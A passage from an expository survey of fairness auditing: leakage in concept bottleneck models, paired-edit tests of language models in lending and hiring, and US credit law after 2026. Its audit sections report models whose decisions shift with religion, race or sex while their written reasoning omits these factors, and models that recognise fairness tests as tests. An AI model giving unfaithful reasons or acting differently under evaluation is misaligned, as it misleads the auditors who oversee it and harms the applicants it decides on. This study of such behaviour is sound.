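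Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) provided evidence for the second explanation in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They traced concepts back to the inputs and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A model can predict "red wing" accurately without using the wing's pixels if red wings always appear with some other feature in its training photographs.

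*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) made the problem easier to see with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which a model had to tell odd numbers from even ones. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Remove every 3 and every 4 from the images used for training and testing.
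2. Train an encoder to give each image two scores between 0 and 1, one for "this is a 3" and one for "this is a 4". The correct answer to both is now always "no".
3. Train a deciding component to tell odd from even using only those two scores.
4. Test the system on new images of the eight remaining digits.

Of the eight digits other than 3 and 4, four are odd and four are even, so knowing that a digit is neither a 3 nor a 4 does not help to tell whether it is odd or even. The system should have been right about half the time, but it was right about 69% of the time.

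This is possible because the scores are all low but not equally low. The encoder might give a score for "3" of 0.004 to an image of a 7 and 0.001 to an image of a 6. Both scores mean "no", but the encoder computes them from the pixels, so images with similar shapes tend to get similar scores. Lockhart and colleagues explain that the scores preserve some of the structure of the original images. The deciding component can then learn which tiny scores tend to go with odd digits.

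When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different deciding component, the model was right 67.3% of the time. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to 50.5%. They also ran a version that kept the 3s and 4s. The two concepts identify about one digit in five in that version, so a model that used only their meaning could get those digits right and guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 60%. The actual accuracy was 59.6% with rounded scores and 64.2% with unrounded scores.

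Rounding worked so well in the first version because it made every explanation the same, "no" and "no". When the correct answers vary, an encoder can still decide borderline cases based on neighbourhood, as in the earlier example of "stable employment".

Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which uncertainty about the concept was a sign of the right answer. A model with rounded concepts was 51.9% accurate, little better than chance. They then ran the encoder many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounded each result and passed on the share of "yes" votes. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on this dataset but stayed at chance on the digits without 3s and 4s. A lender should be more cautious about this method. If its encoder is less certain about applicants from neighbourhood 1, the share of votes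 can reveal where an applicant lives, even though each vote is just yes or no.

### Entries that are sufficient but not minimal

Ordinary training, as we saw, does not stop an entry from carrying more than its concept. Almudévar and colleagues call an entry sufficient if it retains everything about the concept, and minimal if it also retains nothing else. To make entries minimal, their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty to the training objective. For each case, training tries to maximise

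log q(y | z) + β Σ log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ D( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ).

The first term rewards correct predictions of the outcome y from the whole explanation z, and the second rewards entries z_j that let one recover the concepts c_j. The third term is the new penalty. It uses D, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the distribution of an entry given the whole input with the distribution predicted from the concept's true value alone. On average, the penalty is at least as large as I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that the entry carries about the input beyond the concept, so if the penalty reaches zero, the leakage from that entry does too.

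For a yes/no concept, the encoder's target output is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the penalty grows with the squared distance from that target. The model then adds random noise. If our lender's encoder had been giving high earners slightly different scores in the two neighbourhoods, the penalty would pull both scores towards 3 and the noise would help to hide any remaining difference.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some features of each image off the list of concepts and measured how much the entries revealed about the omitted features. Their leakage figure is the percentage of the uncertainty about an omitted feature that the entries remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. In one dataset, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted feature was its horizontal position.

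The table compares an ordinary model that passes on scores, a model that passes on yes/no values and predicts each concept in turn, and the minimal model with its strongest penalty. It gives no leakage figure for the yes/no model because the researchers measured that model's unrounded scores, which the deciding component never receives.

| Dataset and task | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, yes/no | Accuracy, minimal |
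| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPI3D: object shape | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D: object shape | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10: everyday objects | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| CUB: bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2: animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from leakage. The minimal and yes/no models were about equally accurate, which suggests that the concepts alone allow an accuracy of only 25–30%. The penalty barely reduced concept accuracy. All the models recognised the concepts perfectly in these two datasets, and in the other three the minimal model's concept accuracy was at most half a percentage point lower than the ordinary model's.

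A small amount of leakage can make a large difference. With the weakest penalty, the minimal model's leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty removed hardly any leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult when images vary a lot.

In each of the first two datasets, they also omitted one feature that was irrelevant to the task. The ordinary model's entries still removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about an object's vertical position in MPI3D and 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D. The minimal model's figures were zero. So an encoder may pass on information that doesn't improve its predictions, and a lender cannot assume that an applicant's group will be absent from the explanation just because it doesn't help predict default.

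### Scores for leakage

Almudévar and colleagues could measure leakage about particular features because they had chosen which ones to omit. Other researchers have looked for a single score, usually based on the outcome that the model predicts. Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as

I(Y; E | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | E, C),

where Y is the outcome and C the true values of the concepts. This is the number of bits by which the explanation improves on the true concepts as a guide to the outcome. They tested their estimates on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably when they came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

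Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already used the same definition to find where a model relies on leakage. They build a decision tree from the true yes/no concepts. At the end of each branch, they check whether splitting the cases further by the encoder's scores for that branch's concepts improves the prediction of the outcome. Suppose a branch contains applicants with "stable employment: yes", and those whose score for that concept is above 0.93 default less often than the rest. The improvement in predicting default from splitting at 0.93 is the leakage on that branch, and an auditor can see which applicants it affects.

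*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a leakage score that compares two simple classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the predicted ones. The score averages the second classifier's advantage over the first as concepts are added one at a time, so it doesn't require estimating information in bits. A value near 1 indicates heavy leakage.

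These scores all concern the outcome. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also considers leakage between concepts, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). An entry leaks in this sense if it reveals more about a second concept than the true value of its own concept does. An auditor could adapt the idea by treating the applicant's group as the second concept.

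### Concepts with no meaning

Another way to detect leakage is to make the concepts meaningless and see whether the model still works. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so a picture of a cat might receive the labels for a truck. Shuffling preserves how often each label and combination of labels occurs, but the labels no longer contain any information about their images. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

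On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, random guessing would score 1%. An ordinary model with yes/no concepts and the paper's own model, which also uses yes/no concepts, both scored 1.0%. A model that represents correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. In a "label-free" model, a language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, supplies their values as continuous scores. This model scored 65.3%, almost as high as with the correct labels.

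A second test replaced each model's predicted concepts with their correct values. The other models became more accurate, but the label-free model became much less accurate because it had relied on information in its concept scores that the correct values did not contain.

The shuffling test requires retraining, so it evaluates a way of building models rather than the model a lender has deployed. It also can't detect an encoder that has learned a real concept but decides borderline cases by neighbourhood, because shuffling leaves no real concept to learn.

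Wang and Paschke explain why meaningless concepts can be so useful. In the models they study, a pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, 512 of them in most of their experiments, and each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. With 512 independent sums, someone could solve for the entire list. Wang and Paschke prove that if a linear rule can separate the classes using the original numbers, then with high probability a linear rule can also separate them using the scores of enough random concepts. The number of concepts required grows in proportion to the length of the list.

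In practice, far fewer than 512 can be enough. Wang and Paschke used random dictionary phrases as concepts for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With 64 phrases, the model was right 90% of the time, compared with about 95% for a classifier that saw all the original numbers. In another comparison with about 60 concepts, random phrases gave 89.2% accuracy, and two methods of choosing meaningful concepts gave 90.9% and 91.2%. Choosing meaningful concepts helped more for recognising 200 species of bird, where 400 random concepts gave 52.2% and meaningful ones gave 65.1%.

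The proof holds for any classes. If a linear rule can determine a person's sex from the original numbers, a deciding component with enough concept scores can probably do so too, whatever the concepts are called.

To reduce leakage, Wang and Paschke replace the single list of concepts with a tree in which each branching point uses only a few. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy with random concepts to 76.5%, which is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. Meaningful concepts gave 91.6%.

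### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model will recognise reptiles poorly if its list omits "scales".

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let R be whatever the entries carry besides the concepts.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The leaked part contains everything in the input that helps to predict the outcome and that the concepts leave out.
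- Localisation: what a concept reveals about the outcome is in the part of its entry that changes when a person corrects the concept.

The second condition is meant to ensure that an expert can still correct a wrong entry and expect the prediction to improve, which is one of the main attractions of concept bottlenecks.

In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to recognise birds from an incomplete list of 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional entries with no assigned meaning, and its training rewarded correct predictions made after all 22 concepts had been corrected. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the additional entries. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well.

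The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five entries with the largest weights for each species, and the models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two models without the additional entries, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the field's usual measures.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, weakens the claim about corrections. It proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within any chosen margin.

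Suppose, for example, that people with high incomes always repay their loans and others never do. The encoder records the wrong income for one applicant in ten, but an unlabelled entry flags each error, and the deciding component has learned to reverse any flagged income. Every decision is right, and both conditions hold. If a loan officer then corrects the income entries without changing the flags, the deciding component reverses the corrected values, and one decision in ten becomes wrong.

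Verghese and colleagues found that the training method Espinosa Zarlenga used reduced the harm when people corrected every concept, but did not reliably do so when they corrected only some. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the error made such harm much rarer and smaller.

Even if every correction helped, the sufficiency condition would be a problem for a lender that wants to certify its decisions. Suppose neighbourhood helps to predict default among people with the same income. Sufficiency then requires R to carry that information. Neighbourhood is a proxy for the applicant's group in our example population, so the explanation must contain an unnamed proxy. The model becomes more accurate because the deciding component receives information that the auditor cannot read, and an auditor who has examined and approved 22 concepts has learned nothing about the other 500 entries.

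Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may exploit misleading correlations in ways that violate fairness or privacy, but he regards this as a general problem with neural networks and does not try to solve it. He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful. This is reasonable if the aim is to let an expert guide the model, but certification requires a claim about everything the deciding component receives. A lender whose list of concepts is incomplete could either add neighbourhood explicitly, so that someone can decide whether to allow it, or accept less accurate predictions.

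### Measuring a protected attribute

Most of these studies measure how much an explanation reveals about the outcome or the input, which is not the same as how much it reveals about a protected attribute. Suppose that default in our population depends only on income, and the encoder still marks each applicant's neighbourhood by word order. Neighbourhood adds nothing to a prediction of default once income is known, so Makonnen and colleagues' score is zero. But the explanation carries 0.297 bits of information about the applicant's group and permits an acceptance gap of 60 percentage points, as before.

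The opposite error is also possible. If an entry contained hidden information about whether an applicant owned a car, and car owners defaulted less often, the score would rise even if car ownership had nothing to do with the group.

An auditor would need two other quantities. One is I(A; E), all the information the explanation gives about the group, which limits the acceptance gap. The other is I(A; E | C), the part that goes beyond what the true concepts reveal. In the example, the true incomes account for 0.029 bits of I(A; E) and leakage for the other 0.268. None of the experiments above reports either quantity for race, sex or religion.

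*What do your logits know?* (2026) comes a little closer, although it does not study concept bottlenecks. It finds that when a model answers a question about an image, the scores it gives to its highest-ranked outputs reveal features of the image that the question was not about. The paper describes these features as stand-ins for sensitive attributes such as race and gender, which it does not test directly.

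Tong and colleagues measured gender in a concept bottleneck. They used 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying and pedalling. Of these people, 10,794 were labelled male and 9,998 female. A language model suggested the concepts, mostly objects or places such as "kettle" and "beach". The researchers hoped that a model restricted to such concepts would ignore faces and clothing.

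The researchers first measured how well one can guess a person's gender from the activity that the model predicts. Even correct predictions would reveal something about gender, because women and men appear in different activities in the photographs. The researchers therefore added random errors to the true activities until these were only as accurate as the model's predictions, and measured how well one could guess gender from them. Bias amplification is the difference between the two results.

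| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, with no further training | 30.7% | 7.12% |
| Ordinary network trained on CLIP's image data | 44.1% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.5% | 8.19% |

The bottleneck reduced bias amplification by only about 6% relative to the ordinary network. Since most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender, Tong and colleagues suspect leakage. One photograph of someone frying food shows how leakage might go unnoticed. The concepts that contributed most to the prediction, such as a stove and a kitchen, were sensible. But 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest combined. When the researchers kept only the top 25 concepts, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking".

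Limiting the number of active concepts reduced the bias, but some leakage remained. Also training the model against an adversary that predicted gender from the model's output gave the best results, reducing bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy.

These figures measure how much the predicted activity reveals about gender, so they correspond to an audit of the lender's decisions, not its explanations. The concept scores may reveal far more than the predictions do.

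## Experiments that change the attribute shown to a language model

An auditor who cannot inspect a language model can still change the text it reads, which may be a whole loan application or résumé. In a paired-edit test, the auditor submits two versions of a file that differ only in a cue to the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated religious affiliation, and compares the decisions. Researchers have long tested employers similarly, by sending them matching applications under different names.

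### What a paired edit measures

The test is close to the first definition, no direct input. It uses a cue in place of A and checks whether the decision stays the same when the cue changes and the rest of the file does not. A difference shows that the decision depends on the cue if it is larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same file. Finding no difference shows nothing about files the auditor did not try.

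A paired edit, such as changing the name on a résumé, leaves the schooling and work history unchanged, so it does not measure the effect of a person's attribute on their whole life. Suppose our lender uses a language model that has learned the rule "approve if income is high and N = 0". Changing the applicant's name has no effect. Changing the address from neighbourhood 1 to neighbourhood 0 turns a refusal into an approval for every high earner, so the approval rate rises by 50 percentage points. Neither edit reveals the effect of the group itself, which is 40 points in our population.

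Names also suggest social class, so editing a name changes more than the race or sex shown to the model. Because the auditor assigns the cue, it has no connection to the applicant's qualifications. *PopResume* argues that such tests cannot separate the influence of race through education and experience from its influence through names and addresses. Its own résumés follow US population statistics to preserve the usual relationships between race and qualifications.

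### Influences that the stated reasons leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the paired-edit test and used it to check models' explanations. They asked seven language models to reason in writing and then accept or reject each applicant. The three tasks used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each model and task, the procedure was as follows:

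1. Sort the files into ten clusters and show three files from each to a language model, which suggests factors that might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. Have a language model write instructions for adding and removing each factor, and use them to make two versions of a file. Discard factors whose edits also change something else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
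3. Drop any factor that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original files.
4. Submit both versions to the tested model, starting with 20 files per cluster and doubling the number at each stage.
5. Among the pairs with different decisions, drop the factor if the reasoning cites it more than 30% of the time. Otherwise, test whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain, allowing for the number of factors under test.

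In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 inputs, a net difference of about 93 approvals. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applicant's finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. The stated reason for rejecting one version was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. The stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

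The 93 approvals are the net of gains and losses, so the sentence may have affected more than 93 applicants. The statistical test would miss an influence if its gains and losses cancelled out.

Every unmentioned effect of sex favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. The procedure also found factors that nobody had specified in advance. For example, three models approved more loans when the application suggested fluent English. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect a bias and leave the user to decide whether it is objectionable.

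Under the 30% threshold, a factor can count as unmentioned even if the reasoning cites it in a quarter of the flipped decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues report that the exact threshold matters little, because models tend to cite a factor either rarely or most of the time. To test the whole procedure, they instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors, sometimes telling it to hide this in its reasoning. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly.

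Citing a factor does not make its influence acceptable. Grok 4.1 Fast's answers mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models' answers did. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers to the original files, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some answers mentioned an applicant's background but added that it was irrelevant to the loan, and the software that checked the reasoning could mistake such a disclaimer for a citation. Grok's short list of unmentioned influences is therefore weak evidence that its decisions don't depend on race or sex.

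Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found effects of race and sex in hiring that the models did not mention. They gave models résumés under different names, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the differences reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11.

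Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' written reasoning for references to race or gender, by keyword and with another model, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic cue changed, and found no acknowledgment of the cue in its reasoning for any of them.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing what happens inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of the text as a list of numbers, v. Their method, for one attribute and one layer, is:

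1. Average these lists over texts about one group, then over otherwise similar texts about the other.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each number normally varies, and scale it to length 1. The result is a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

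Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. The formula moves every résumé to the same position, b, along u and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it to race and gender at every layer of four open-weight models. The remaining differences in interview rates were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

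The method also worked on résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the intervention reduced this preference. College names also suggest prestige and region, but the researchers had found the direction for race using texts about other people in which race was explicit, so the reduction is evidence that the models were responding to race.

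The intervention only reduces the measured effects. It fixes the representation along one direction for each attribute, and the model may encode the same information in other ways, so a lender could not use the intervention to prove that A does not influence any application.

### How the test affects the result

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men than for women, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

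Besides names, titles and pronouns, the male and female résumés differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four models again. When Mistral acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.19%, and the male-coded descriptions raised it by another 2.48%. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no statistically clear effect in either role. The descriptions had an effect in all eight combinations of model and role, while the names, titles and pronouns had a clear effect in only four.

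An auditor who reported only the combined difference would not know how much of it came from directly stating the applicant's sex. Measuring that share would not settle whether the descriptions are a disallowed path, since "technical lead" might be relevant to the job.

Keita and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them. The studies also used different prompts and mostly different models.

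Random variation can also look like discrimination. When Keita and colleagues asked for lists of suitable jobs, the lists for the male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. But in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for men and women overlapped about as much as two lists the model produced from the same prompt.

Vohra and Ravikiran studied how the design of a test affects its result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using names as the only cue to race and gender. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

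Several features of the test could have misled an auditor:

- Identical files: When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties say nothing specific about race.
- Visible tests: Asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure was 2%.
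- Order: The first application in a list gained 0.11 of a rank on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the data do not establish that the effect of order is really larger.
- Unequal files: With one rewording of the instructions, Black applicants seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The Black names had appeared on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 in a comparison of the same applications.

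The paper's experiments could have missed small demographic effects, so its conclusion that an audit's result depends more on how the audit is constructed than on demographic bias is too strong. When the researchers added an artificial disparity of 0.50 of a rank to some rankings, their method estimated it at 0.48, but it could not reliably detect a disparity of 0.10. For hiring, they later collected enough data to rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 of a rank. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

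Their prompts were also very short. Karvonen and Marks found little difference between groups with simple prompts and larger differences after they added details about a company. A lender relying on a paired-edit test should therefore run it with the prompt, answer format and ordering it uses for real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise warn that passing a test in one format does not certify a model for another.

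### Deciding from the written reason alone

In the experiments on stated reasoning, the model that made the decision had read the whole file, so information in the file could affect the decision without passing through the stated reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4 cited the applicant's debts to justify a refusal and did not mention religion, the omission did not show that religion had no effect.

Suppose our lender turns this into a true text bottleneck, in which a second model decides from the first model's written reason alone. The second model cannot respond directly to the applicant's religion, which is not in its input, but religion can still affect the decision through the first model's choice of words. In the two versions of the Claude application, the first reason presents the applicant's debts as disqualifying, and the second presents the same debts as acceptable. The second model would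 probably refuse the first version and approve the second, just as Claude did.

If a reason gives away the verdict, the second model is almost redundant. Researchers who evaluate explanations call this label leakage, where the label is the correct answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied it using yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful explanation would mention that people can ride horses. Adding "The answer is True" makes the answer easier to predict without explaining it.

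The usual way to score an explanation is to measure how much it helps a model predict the answer. RORA is designed to exclude the help that comes from leakage. It trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and identifies the words that this model relies on. Another model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. RORA then trains an evaluator to make predictions that stay accurate across all the versions, which makes it less likely to rely on words that leak the answer.

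| Explanation | Score without the correction | RORA score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer combined into a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Without the correction, stating the answer scored more than five times as high as giving the facts. A lender would also reward stating the answer if it trained its first model to write reasons that let the second predict the right decision. RORA detects words that reveal the answer, but our auditor also needs to know whether the text reveals the applicant's group.

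*Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) measured this in résumés written by language models. The researchers took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés. The researchers then removed the names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the original name from the remaining words.

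The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. It relied on words that look neutral. Both models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann*, which the researchers had already converted to a form covering both sexes, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. A human reader would learn the same fact from any of these words, as with "income: high" and "high income" in our earlier example.

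If the groups are of equal size and we ignore sampling error, an accuracy of 82.5% means that the text, treated as a bottleneck, carries at least 0.33 bits about gender and permits an acceptance gap of at least 65 percentage points. For Gemini, the figures are 0.46 bits and 75 points. A deciding model could produce these gaps from the text, but Leininger and colleagues did not test whether one would. Ethnicity was much harder to recover, with accuracies between 50% and 57%.

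Keita and colleagues studied the actual reasons models gave in short hiring recommendations. The recommendations for women used relatively more adjectives of warmth, and those for men more adjectives of assertiveness, largely because the models repeated words from the résumés. When the descriptions were held fixed, changing the name, title and pronouns had a statistically clear effect on only one of 16 measures. This is mildly reassuring, but counting adjectives would not detect a difference between two neutral nouns such as *Fachkraft* and *Profi*.

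### What removing names achieves

If a lender removes the name before any model reads the file, and no email address or other entry repeats it, the decision cannot depend on the name. Leininger and colleagues, by contrast, removed the names after the models had written the résumés, when the names had already affected the wording. If the models had written from the anonymous profiles alone, the résumés could not have revealed which name the researchers would later assign.

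Real files contain other cues to an attribute. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Language models identified both attributes almost perfectly. When they removed cues one type at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough for the model to identify ethnicity. It inferred gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies together, and each made its guess more accurate.

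These cues also affected decisions. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men tended to do best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women often ranked near the bottom. When each résumé competed against a version without the added cues, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking the models for a short reason before the verdict did not reliably reduce this gap, and the average rose slightly to 7.2 points.

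Membership of a robotics club could be evidence of ability, so Tan and colleagues ran a test in which only the stated languages differed, for jobs that did not require a particular language. The Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested. They chose deliberately stereotypical cues, so the results show what models can respond to, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

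In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names, locations and contact details masked. They measured the share of each racial group that scored at or above a model's median. For GPT-4o, the share was 76.6% for Asian candidates and 59.3% for Native American candidates. Across nine general-purpose models, the lowest group's share was between 64% and 81% of the highest group's. The researchers work for Eightfold.ai, whose own hiring model did better, with a ratio of 96%. The results show that decisions can still carry information about race when names are masked, but they do not prove that the models inferred anyone's race, because real candidates also differ in their qualifications.

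## What legal rules prohibit

A hiring model that is not given applicants' names can still recommend one racial group more often than another. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on which rule applies, because legislators and courts have defined using an attribute in different ways. US law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that harms one group more without adequate justification, and a company can be liable for it even if it intended no harm.

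### US credit law since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed attributes. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules under the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended it in April 2026 through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July.

Comment 2(p)-4 of the official interpretation of Regulation B sets the rule for statistical credit scores: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." This ban predates the 2026 amendments, which removed only a reference to disparate impact from the comment. A score may include age if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A lender can therefore give a 70-year-old extra points for age but cannot deduct any. None of the four definitions distinguishes between using an attribute in someone's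 favor and using it against them.

The ban is a version of no direct input, and it rules out some of the corrections researchers have proposed. The car insurer had to use A as a variable to subtract it from a driver's taste for red cars, and Chiappa and Gillam's method of correcting applicants' neighbourhoods also requires A. A credit score can comply with comment 2(p)-4 but fail the counterfactual definition, and a lender that used A to correct the score would then violate the comment.

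A different part of the amendments applies to the top-up rule, which approves a third of the low earners in group 1. The Act allows special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. For-profit lenders could previously restrict such a programme to people of a particular race or sex, but the amended rule forbids them to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. If A is race, a for-profit lender can no longer defend the top-up rule as a special purpose programme, even though the rule gives both groups the same approval rate.

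Comment 6(a)-2 governs criteria that do not mention a protected attribute. Until July 2026, a practice could violate the Act if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. This rule, called the effects test, is the credit version of disparate impact. The new comment covers neutral criteria only if they "function as proxies" for protected characteristics and someone has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

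The lender that approves applicants with high incomes who live in neighbourhood 0 has an acceptance gap of 40 percentage points. It would have had to justify its rule under the old comment. Under the new one, no gap is large enough to be a violation in itself, and a rejected applicant has to show that the lender used neighbourhood in order to favour one group.

### The argument over the effects test

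The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Act. When the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment and housing, it pointed to statutory phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" an employee or "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no similar phrase. Since 1977, regulators had relied on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 report in which a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as the lender's motives. The CFPB gave such reports much less weight than the text.

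The CFPB also had practical reasons. A lender that fears liability for the effects of its policies may start to consider race or sex when it designs them, or may avoid new policies that would expand credit. The CFPB added that pressure to balance outcomes by race could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Some commenters argued that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment law. Others pointed out that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that "on the basis of" does not describe consequences, and that the punitive damages provision may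 refer to degrees of intention, with recklessness at the lower end.

Earlier court decisions did not settle whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had found that it does, though with little discussion of its text, and two had assumed it does without deciding.

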